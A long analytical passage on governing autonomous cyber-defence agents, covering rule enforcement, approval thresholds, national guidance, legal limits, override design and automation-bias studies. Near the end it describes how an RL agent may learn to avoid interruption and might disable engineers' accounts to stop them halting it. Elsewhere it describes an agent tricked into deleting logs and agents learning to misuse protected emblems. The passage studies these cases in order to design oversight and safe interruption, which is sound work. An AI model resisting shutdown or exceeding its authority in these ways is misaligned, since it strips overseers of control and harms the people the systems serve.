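"Isolate compromised machines at night if necessary" sounds clear but leaves the agent to decide nearly everything. It doesn't specify whether a single alert makes a machine compromised, whether the order database counts as a machine, or whether night is over when the warehouse opens at five. A usable set of rules has to fix:

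- the action, and how long it lasts
- the hosts it applies to
- the evidence the agent needs, and how recent that evidence must be
- the hours when the rule applies
- who authorises the action, and who answers for the rule
- what happens when two rules conflict
- what happens when no rule applies

The security team can't settle all of this alone. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that "all defensive problems are political problems". For example, isolating the order database would cause an outage for the warehouse, so the warehouse manager should agree to any rule that allows it before the agent uses that rule.

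### How REGARD checks a proposed action

In *REGARD*, Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023) turned rules of engagement into software that sits between the part of a defensive agent that plans a response and the part that carries it out. They found no earlier intrusion response system with a second check of this kind.

Someone who knows the business writes each rule as an if-then statement. The "if" half names the source of the proposed action, such as a username or network address, the type of action, and its target. The "then" half allows the action, denies it, or allows and logs it, and can name a substitute action. For example, one rule for a website denies any attempt to delete something on the site and returns a "not found" error. A rule can also call a custom program when the check is too complicated for simple matching.

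REGARD then handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. The planning software sends REGARD the action, its source and its target.
2. REGARD compares them with the rules.
3. It keeps the action, replaces it or denies it.
4. It sends the result to the software that carries out actions.

If no rule matches, REGARD denies the action. If several match, it applies the most restrictive one. For example, if one rule forbids deleting anything in a "users" folder and another allows deleting the "admin" folder inside it, the agent may not delete the "admin" folder. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that denying by default creates more work, because someone has to write a rule for every action the agent might need.

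Panigrahi and colleagues illustrated REGARD with four rules, two for a website and two for a network, and showed the code for one test. In that test, the agent proposed opening a connection to a server that looks up internet addresses, and REGARD blocked it. But all four rules deny actions, and REGARD denies unmatched actions anyway, so it would have blocked the same actions with no rules. The demonstration code also has no step for passing on allowed actions. The test therefore shows that REGARD can stop an agent, but not that it can let the right actions through. They report no measurements of delays, errors or attacks stopped.

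The code also matches addresses as text, so a rule about 10.10.10.20 would match 10.10.10.201 too, because the longer address contains the shorter one. If the rule permits isolation, this error would let the agent disconnect the wrong machine.

REGARD's bigger limitation is that each request omits the strength of the evidence, the time, the duration of the action and the number of hosts that the agent has already isolated. REGARD could therefore enforce "never isolate the payment server", but not "isolate the payment server only if two sources confirm an attack", unless someone wrote a custom program to fetch the evidence from elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues also say that some actions should need a person's confirmation, but they don't list asking a person among the constraints.

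The planning software doesn't wait for a reply either, so if REGARD denies a request to isolate a host, the agent may carry on as though the host were isolated. Nyberg and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when a full queue stopped some of their commands from running.

### Matching authority to risk

REGARD enforces rules but doesn't help an owner decide how much to allow. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) address that question in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a survey by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute. They point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step, but that some actions, such as wiping a user's computer, are risky to leave to it. They recommend that policymakers set targets for capability and trustworthiness that match the risk of the decisions an agent may make alone. The result might resemble the levels of autonomy for self-driving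 cars, with the level depending on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do.

The proposal, which draws partly on interviews with 23 experts, gives no values for the thresholds, but an owner can set them from its own acceptance test. Suppose the retail company lets an agent isolate ordinary servers without approval only if it wrongly isolates one at most once in 100 nights. By the earlier formula, demonstrating that rate takes 300 quiet nights without an error. Agent B has only 200, so an engineer has to keep approving its server isolations.

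Lohn and colleagues add that thresholds might vary with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON alert levels do. This makes sense during a known attack, when a larger share of alerts is real. But if the number of alerts alone raised the level, a faulty detection rule would give the agent more authority when its evidence was worst, and an attacker could do the same with fake alerts. A person should therefore have to declare the higher level.

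Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for critical infrastructure. Its first part, the "autonomy envelope", lists permitted actions, assets that the agent may never alter, time limits, and a safe state to fall back on if sensors fail or confidence drops. The second part sets the point at which a person must step in:

IF *t* > *T* OR confidence < τ<sub>C</sub> OR risk > τ<sub>R</sub> OR externality > τ<sub>X</sub>, escalate and restrict actions

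The first condition is a time limit, and the other three cover the agent's confidence that the threat is real, the risk of the action, and its effects on systems someone else owns. The operator chooses all four limits.

The retail company needs a separate confidence limit for each action and type of host, since one alert justifies isolating a workstation but not a server. If the limit were 50% for every action, the agent would wake an engineer over workstations it should isolate at once.

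Any one of the four conditions is enough to require approval, so requests also add up quickly. If each condition applied to 10% of proposed actions, independently of the others, 34% of actions would go to a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring both needless and missed escalations, which would help an operator set better limits.

Rules can easily conflict. REGARD lists deception both as an example of an action that an agent may take automatically and as one that triggers escalation. Under its principle that the stricter rule wins, the agent would have to ask before placing any decoy, though decoys rarely interrupt anyone. An owner should look for such conflicts before the agent goes into service, because the stricter rule isn't always the one the owner meant.

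### What national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), covers language-model agents in general and tells organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out an agent that can isolate a server without approval.

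For riskier actions, the guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person's approval is necessary. It recommends approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records. Restoring a host is a kind of system reset, so it would need approval too. The agencies also advise against letting an agent change its own privileges, and want a person to review any request to delete logs.

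One of their scenarios shows why a rule has to cover who is making the request. A company gives an agent broad permission to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own account has permission to, even though the insider had no right to order it.

Under the guidance, designers should also make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, since a late payment seldom does much harm. But if a defensive agent stops, the attack continues. Its rules should therefore specify what it does while it waits, such as watching the host closely and blocking only the suspicious connection.

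The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes. As with paired detectors, this adds little protection if the agents make the same mistakes, which is likely if they run on the same model.

Britain's NCSC followed in August with interim guidance, which *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises as sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the agency wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions, to acting with a person approving each step, to acting alone. The controls should get stronger as its autonomy increases. Heaton adds that organisations shouldn't rely on safety features built into the model.

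The NCSC's plans for Cyber Shield are bolder, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that individual organisations would still control the agents. Presumably, then, each organisation would still have to decide what its agents may do.

| Proposal | What it limits | What happens in unclear cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Action, source and target | The software denies the action | Four example rules and one test |
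| Lohn and colleagues | Autonomy at each level of risk | Left to later policy | Literature and expert interviews |
| Yazdinejad and colleagues | Actions, assets, duration and effects on outsiders | The agent asks a person or falls back to reduced authority | Argument from an invented power-grid scenario |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Tasks, permissions and costly actions | The agent stops and asks a person | Expert advice, with no trial of the rules |

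None of these sources measures whether written rules reduce outages or let more attacks succeed. The closest evidence comes from the simulations described earlier, in which action masks improved a ship defender's score and budgets cut needless restores.

### Acting on other people's systems

A company can generally disconnect its own machines, although contracts and employment law may limit how it does so. It has no general right to disconnect machines that belong to others. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make unauthorised access a crime, and neither has a general exception for victims who hack back.

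Suppose the retail company's agent traces stolen customer records to a server at a dental practice, which the attacker has also broken into. If the agent logged in and deleted the records, it would be breaking into another victim's computer and might take down the practice's appointment system. Panigrahi and colleagues include counterattack among the responses an agent could compute, but say that any rule affecting a foreign network first needs an explicit definition and close scrutiny. An ordinary company should forbid its agent to counterattack.

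The rules of engagement depend on an accurate list of what the company owns. A supplier may own a computer in the company's warehouse, and a cloud provider owns the machines the company rents. The agent should act on machines that others own only in ways the company's contract with the owner allows.

Some actions inside the company's own network can still harm outsiders. If the company blocks a supplier's connection at its firewall, the supplier may miss its orders. Yazdinejad and colleagues would send such a case to a person, and they want operators of connected systems to agree in advance on how to notify one another. An automatic isolation in one country's power grid could disturb a neighbouring country's supply, and the neighbour might take it for a hostile act.

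It may also be unclear who is liable when an agent overreacts. Lohn and colleagues note that similar questions arise with existing security products, and in 2023 they saw no need for immediate regulation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. A simple first step is to have a named person sign every rule.

### Agents that might imitate the Red Cross

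Military agents face further limits under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, describe an unusual risk in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). An agent trained to reduce successful attacks might learn that attackers seldom target the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If it can already create decoys, it might start making a military network look like one of the ICRC's.

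Kwik and Wiese argue that an agent that misuses a protected emblem would break the law even if its operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse, and even if it fooled nobody, because the ban is absolute. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the purpose is purely defensive. Lawyers disagree about whether posing as the enemy is lawful, and about whether a web domain or network address counts as a protected "indicator".

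They cite no case of an agent using the emblem this way. Their argument also assumes an enemy who respects the emblem, since an agent would gain nothing by using it against criminals who attack hospitals anyway. A language-model agent that can write its own web pages could do this, but the trained agents in the CAGE challenges couldn't have, because they chose from a short list of decoys.

Kwik and Wiese suggest further training under human supervision to teach agents which signs and addresses they may not copy. A fixed set of approved decoy templates would be a stronger safeguard, because it works regardless of what the agent has learned. Kwik and Wiese also point to the ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem, which relies on digital certificates that an agent would be very unlikely to forge.

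Perfidy is a separate, narrower offence. It means gaining an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, then betraying that trust to kill, injure or capture. The legal writer Sean K. Price (2020) describes the rule against it as more flexible than the rules on recognised emblems. A defensive decoy is rarely perfidy because it doesn't usually harm anyone.

Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei consider deception between machines in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). In their example, unmanned vehicles broadcast the signals of a medical convoy, the enemy's AI holds its fire, and the vehicles then attack and kill people. They argue that existing law covers this, because the enemy's system acted on the false signal just as a person would have. They leave open how the law should treat a deception that an agent discovered by itself, and how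 much the agent's owners would need to have foreseen.

### Hospitals, power and other essential services

Operators of essential services have legal duties to keep them running. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires hospitals, energy suppliers and the other operators it covers to plan for backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, whether or not they are attacks. If an agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system, the hospital could therefore have to report an incident, with an early warning due within 24 hours if the disruption is serious enough.

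In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patients' electronic records in an emergency. An agent that disabled every account on the records system could make that procedure unusable. Neither law specifies when software may isolate a machine, so the hospital has to turn its general duties into specific rules.

One such rule might forbid the agent to isolate equipment that is monitoring or treating a patient. Another might let an engineer isolate the medication records only after the senior nurse on duty confirms that the wards have usable copies. Forbidding an action can also be unsafe. If ransomware is spreading towards the medication records, waiting for the nurse could put patients at risk, so the hospital should prepare the copies in advance and keep the wait short.

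Yazdinejad and colleagues would let an agent defending a power grid isolate parts of the computer network and filter traffic. The agent would need human authorisation to operate physical switches or change the settings of protection relays, which cut the power when they detect a dangerous fault. But isolating part of the network can leave the control room unable to monitor a substation, so the rule should require a check beforehand that the substation can run safely on its own.

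### A rule set for 20,000 hosts

The retail company's rules could fit on a page:

| Action | Hosts | Evidence | Hours | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a light scan or place an approved decoy | All | None | Any | Agent |
| Isolate for 15 minutes | Workstations | One alert from the past 10 minutes | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agent |
| Extend that isolation until a person reviews it | Workstations | Confirmation from a source the host can't alter | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agent |
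| Isolate | Workstations | One alert from the past 10 minutes | 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Analyst on duty |
| Isolate | Ordinary servers | An alert, separate confirmation and a fresh dependency check | Any | On-call engineer |
| Block all but approved connections | Essential servers | An alert and separate confirmation | Any | On-call engineer |
| Isolate or shut down | Essential servers | An alert, separate confirmation and a fresh dependency check | Any | On-call engineer and the manager whose department uses the server |
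| Restore | All | Confirmed compromise and a saved copy of the disk | Any | On-call engineer |
| Act on a system the company doesn't own, change its own permissions or delete logs | – | – | Never | Nobody |

The earlier caps on isolations still apply. If rules conflict, the agent follows the stricter one. If no rule applies, the agent takes no disruptive action, keeps monitoring and calls the on-call engineer. Software outside the agent checks each action against the rules immediately before it runs, and notifies the agent if the action is denied. The head of security is responsible for the rules and reviews every denial.

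At 2:10 one morning, an alert reports ransomware on a laptop in accounts. The agent isolates the laptop for 15 minutes. Records from a network switch show that the laptop had been trying to connect to 60 other machines, so the agent extends the isolation. An engineer copies the disk and restores the laptop in the morning. One clerk loses half a day's work, and the ransomware doesn't spread.

The following week, at 11 p.m., an alert flags the computer that runs the warehouse's packing line. The inventory lists it as a workstation, because it is an old desktop, and also as one of the 40 essential servers. The workstation rule would let the agent isolate it at once, but the stricter server rule applies, and it requires separate confirmation and approval from the engineer and the warehouse manager. The engineer finds that an administrator's scan for faulty printers caused the alert, and packing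 continues. If the attack had been real, the same rule would have given the attacker extra time.

The rules handle the third incident badly. At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, an attacker logs in with an administrator's stolen password and uses the company's own software-distribution system to install ransomware on 200 workstations an hour. The agent isolates 20 of them in the first hour, which is its cap. Two separate logs show that one account is behind every installation, but no rule covers disabling accounts. The agent therefore leaves the account active and calls the engineer, who doesn't answer until 2 a.m. By then, 180 compromised workstations are still connected. Disabling that account at the start might have prevented most of the damage.

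The company could add a rule that lets the agent disable an administrator's account for 15 minutes if two separate sources link it to suspicious installations on more than ten hosts. But an attacker might trigger the rule on purpose to lock the administrators out, so the company would need an emergency account that the agent can't disable, with its password kept offline. The company could have found the gap before deploying the agent by replaying past attacks against the draft rules and listing every point where no rule applied.

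## Giving humans the power to stop and reverse an action

The retail company's rules name an engineer who must approve the riskier actions, but in the third incident that engineer took an hour to answer. A human override is a person's ability to approve, veto, stop or reverse an agent's action. The experts Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted operators to be able to redirect or shut down a defensive agent, and to see enough of its activity to know when to do so.

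A company can use four arrangements, and will probably want different ones for different actions:

| Arrangement | What the person sees | How long they have | If nobody answers | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The proposed action and the evidence for it | As long as they take, while any attack continues | Nothing happens | Restores, and isolating important servers |
| Veto window | The same, with a countdown | A fixed time, such as 5 minutes | The agent acts | Isolating a server that has a working spare |
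| Action, then review | The completed action, the evidence and who has lost access | Until the action expires | The action ends, unless the rules extend it | Isolating workstations, narrow blocks |
| General stop | The agent's overall activity, such as isolations per hour | Any time | The agent keeps working | A fault behind many wrong actions |

When nobody is on duty, such as at three in the morning, the five-minute veto window gives no real oversight and may only delay the agent.

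### What waiting for approval costs

Suppose an attacker is using a stolen account to take over 20 hosts a minute, and disabling the account would stop the attack. If approval takes 15 minutes, the company loses another 300 hosts. With a five-minute veto window it loses 100, and if the agent acts at once it loses almost none.

Suppose each extra compromised host costs $2,000 to clean up, and wrongly disabling the account costs $50,000. Waiting 15 minutes costs $600,000 if the attack is real. Even if the engineer's decision is always right, waiting is better only when the chance of a real attack is below 7.7%. In the earlier incident, the attacker took 200 hosts an hour, so the same wait would lose 50 hosts, or $100,000. Waiting would then be better if the chance of a real attack were below 33%.

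Many attacks are slower still. Lohn and colleagues point out that copying large files takes time and that automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection, so people have time to make some decisions. The company should therefore drop the approval step only for actions that stop fast-spreading attacks.

### When reviews pile up

A faulty detection rule can greatly increase the time needed to review an agent's actions afterwards. If the agent isolates 22 workstations a day and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews take 3 hours and 40 minutes a day. But if a faulty rule flags 2,000 healthy hosts and the agent isolates them all, the reviews take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts.

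The company's cap of 20 isolations an hour makes the backlog smaller but doesn't eliminate it. One analyst can review six isolations an hour, so the backlog grows by 14 an hour and reaches 140 by the end of a ten-hour night. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the share of alerts that get no decision the uninvestigated rate, which would be 70% here, and treats a high rate as one sign of alert fatigue.

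The same survey cites a large security centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If each alert took 10 minutes to review, an analyst there would spend about 1,667 hours reviewing alerts for every one linked to an attack.

When many alerts trigger isolations at once, the analyst should review their shared cause instead of each host. If 2,000 alerts came from one rule that changed at midnight, the screen should group them and let the analyst reverse the isolations together. An attacker may still be on one of those hosts, so any host with other evidence of compromise should stay isolated until someone checks it.

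### Reversing an action

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that an autonomous action should end after a set time unless a person renews it. The retail company's 15-minute isolations work this way, except that the agent can extend one itself when a separate source confirms the attack. Some isolations will therefore last all night without a person looking at them.

The timer is safer on a network switch or a separate management server. If the agent ran it, a crash would leave hosts isolated indefinitely, and an attacker with administrator rights on an isolated host could change a timer running there.

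Expiry works for isolations, blocks and disabled accounts. Other actions need a saved state, a record of how things were before the agent changed them, stored where neither the agent nor an attacker can alter it. Saved states go out of date. If the agent adds a faulty firewall block at 1 a.m. and an engineer closes a real gap at 2 a.m., reloading the settings saved at midnight removes both changes. Recording each change with the command that undoes it lets the engineer remove only the faulty one. Replacing a database at noon with its midnight copy loses the morning's orders unless another log holds them.

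Staff also need to reconnect systems in the right order. Suppose the company has isolated its login server, order database, warehouse label program and 160 workstations in response to a false alarm. If it reconnects the workstations first, 160 people will try to log in through a server that is still offline. It should start with network addressing and login services, then reconnect databases, then the programs that use them, and finally workstations in batches. After a real attack, staff also have to clean each host before it rejoins the network.

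No override can undo permanent losses such as refused payments, unsaved work and files that were not copied before a host was restored. Of the four arrangements, only requiring approval guarantees that a person has considered such a loss before it happens. But waiting for approval can also cause permanent harm if an attacker steals data in the meantime.

### A stop control that still works during an outage

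Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that an attacker is using the engineers' remote-access system and blocks it. An engineer at home sees the outage growing but can't reach the agent's control page because the agent has cut her connection. Her colleague in the office can't log in either, because the agent has disabled his account.

The stop control needs a path that the agent has no permission to change, such as a management network with its own mobile connection. The accounts that can use the control shouldn't depend on the company's login server. The instructions should be printed, since the network may be down when someone needs them.

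The control should also act on the software that carries out the agent's orders. If 40 isolation orders are waiting in a queue and only the agent is stopped, 40 more hosts will still go offline. The control should withdraw the agent's permissions and empty the queue.

An attacker would also want to use the agent's stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted agents to be interruptible only in ways that their designers specify, and gave a digitally signed message as one possible trigger. The company could give signing keys to several engineers so that it can still stop the agent if one of them loses the phone that holds their key.

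The connection between the agent and its controllers can also fail. Lohn and colleagues note that running an agent in a separate data centre makes it harder to steal but gives attackers more chances to interfere with its communications. If a company makes the agent's permissions lapse whenever it loses contact with its controllers, an attacker could switch off the defence by cutting the connection. The company could instead reduce the agent's authority when contact fails, for example by letting it isolate workstations for 15 minutes and do nothing else.

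Stopping the agent shouldn't automatically reconnect every host it has isolated, since some may still be compromised. The company therefore needs one control that prevents new actions and another that reverses a chosen group of old ones. While the agent is off, the company can rely on ordinary antivirus software, a few fixed playbooks and staff who know how to isolate a host by hand. It should rehearse this with the remote-access system switched off, and measure how long the last queued action takes to stop.

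### How well analysts judge alerts

How well an override works depends on the judgement of the person using it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at one European security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's network for attacks. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from the centre's own systems, two of them true alarms and four false.

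The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases (83%) correctly, but got both the classification and the explanation right in only 22 (31%). They recognised 19 of 24 true alarms and 41 of 48 false ones. Many complained of missing information, although almost all of it was in the logs or the inventory. They apparently struggled to find it under time pressure.

An approval screen should therefore show what the host does, who uses it and which jobs are scheduled to run on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that analysts distinguish false alarms from benign triggers, where the detector correctly spots suspicious-looking behaviour that has an innocent cause. The administrator's scan for faulty printers is a benign trigger. A reviewer who can see that the scan was scheduled can dismiss the alert in seconds.

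*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether frequent false alarms make people worse at this job. Its 51 participants, recruited from computer security courses, a university IT security office and computing mailing lists, judged whether pairs of logins from distant cities were suspicious. The alarms were false 50% of the time for one group and 86% of the time for the other.

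| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms recognised, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Decisions that were correct, average | 75% | 76% |

The share of escalated alarms that were true fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, mostly because the second group had only seven true alarms among 50, although the study presents the fall as a drop in performance. If the second group had been as accurate as the first, only about 39% of the alarms it escalated would have been true. The clearer effect is that the second group took about 40% longer.

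The sessions lasted about an hour, so they can't show how months of false alarms affect an analyst. The study also cites a phishing experiment in which people did miss more attacks when the false alarm rate was 99%. About 91% of the retail company's single alerts are false, which falls between the rates in the two experiments.

### Analysts working with AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that the system is wrong. The best test of it among security analysts is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails. Fifty-six of them saw a phishing triage agent's verdicts and explanations, and each of their queues included one harmless email that the agent called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. A control group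 of 52 sorted emails without the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts missed the attack almost three times as often as they did without the agent. When it wrongly called an email malicious, the difference in analysts' error rate was small enough to be chance. The analysts reasonably trusted verdicts of "harmless" more, since Bono had told them that 95% of those were right, compared with 80% of verdicts of "malicious".

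The results suggest that automation bias is most dangerous when a defensive agent does nothing, because the person overseeing it may stop looking for attacks the agent has missed. The reviewers weren't clearly biased towards the agent's accusations, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, so having people review isolations would leave many mistakes in place.

Studies outside security mostly find smaller effects among trained people:

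- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistake with its help in 29. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, and the general public 18.2%.
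- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work, perhaps because paid online volunteers have little reason to check the advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. An engineer should therefore be able to reject an isolation as easily as approve it. If rejecting requires a written reason, approving should too.

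AI can also improve human judgement. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people and found that those working with a language model had fewer false positives when detecting phishing and missed fewer attacks when detecting intrusions. Bono's analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they reviewed only those the agent had flagged, although in that calculation the agent made no mistakes.

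None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a reviewer's habits change. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models. One manager expected people to skip a review because the model had worked well, then skip it "again and again". Interviewees said inexperience, workload, exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility also contributed. These are opinions, though a few interviewees admitted they didn't always check the models' answers.

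Field trials show a similar change in habits. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a trial in which analysts at first checked everything an AI assistant suggested, and later stepped in only when they thought it necessary. The researchers interpret this as growing trust, since the assistant had proved accurate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on over a year of fieldwork in a working security centre, where analysts could use an AI companion for the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of closing reports. This is good evidence that they found it useful, but the high rate could be due to accurate output or careless checking.

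A company can tell the difference by planting mistakes, as Bono did. It could add one invented isolation request a week, with evidence that clearly points to a scheduled backup, and record how often engineers approve these requests. The software must block the action even if an engineer approves it.

### Whether poor review is better than none

People often defend imperfect reviewers on the grounds that they still catch some mistakes. Whether that justifies having a reviewer depends on what the agent would do without one.

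The retail company gets 22 alerts a day, of which about two are real. As before, a justified isolation averts $100,000 of losses, and each isolation costs $2,000 for a workstation or $50,000 for a server. The table compares reviewers who are as accurate as Moosmann and colleagues' analysts with reviewers who accept the agent's correct and incorrect accusations at the same rates as Bono's reviewers. It excludes the cost of the reviewers' time and any damage that occurs while they decide.

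| | If all are workstations | If all are servers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate none | $0 | $0 |
| Isolate all without review | +$146,000 | −$905,000 |
| Isolate what Moosmann and colleagues' analysts would approve | +$142,000 | −$71,000 |
| Isolate what Bono's analysts would approve | +$142,000 | −$456,000 |

For servers, even poor review is far better than letting the agent act on every alert, but leaving the servers connected is better still. A person's approval doesn't make up for evidence as weak as a single alert. For workstations, requiring prior approval makes results slightly worse, because reviewers reject some justified isolations and the mistakes they prevent would do little harm. These figures rest on error rates from small studies of a different task, but the workstation result would hold for any reviewer who rejects isolation in more than a small share of real attacks.

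The reply is stronger for attacks that the agent misses. Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails an agent calls harmless, since they mostly agree with it. Yet analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent misses one attack in five, reviewing every email instead of only those the agent flags would raise the share of attacks caught from about 70% to 81%. This might be worth the time for a company's most important servers, but not for every laptop.

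Poor review can also be worse than none if it makes the owner less careful elsewhere. Thurner and colleagues found that most of the staff they interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. False positives waste time in a system that only raises alerts, but if an agent also isolates hosts, they cause outages whenever the person approves without checking. A company that removed its cap or its second source of evidence because an engineer was approving each action would be replacing a firm limit with a much weaker one.

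### What overrides teach an agent in training

Overrides can also change what an RL agent learns. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors because the interruptions make carrying boxes less rewarding on average than sorting them.

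A defensive agent could likewise learn to avoid isolating a server, even when isolation is justified, if engineers often stop it before it finishes. If it can disable accounts, it might also learn to disable the engineers' accounts before they can stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of a fact about its surroundings. The agent should then learn as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning method. Both of the methods below estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward *r* to the discounted value *Q* of what comes next:

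- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × (the highest *Q* available in the next state).
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × (the *Q* of the action the agent actually takes next).

If an agent isolates a workstation and would restore it next, but an engineer makes it wait, Sarsa counts the forced wait against the decision to isolate, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. The Q-learning proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so some interruptions have to fail early in training. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a stop button on a live network should work every time.

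Many defenders in the CAGE challenges use PPO. Like Sarsa, PPO learns from its current policy's own actions, so the proof doesn't cover these defenders. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) adapts PPO for drones by adding overrides to some training episodes. The overrides vary in start time, length and supervisor. The policy receives a signal when a supervisor has overridden its previous action, and the training software records the action the policy had proposed. Defensive agents could train in a similar way, although defending a network differs greatly from flying a drone.

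A company can avoid most of the problem by not letting the agent learn while it is in service. If the company later retrains the agent on its logs, it should mark which actions the agent chose and which a person imposed. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes instead is likely to bias the agent too.
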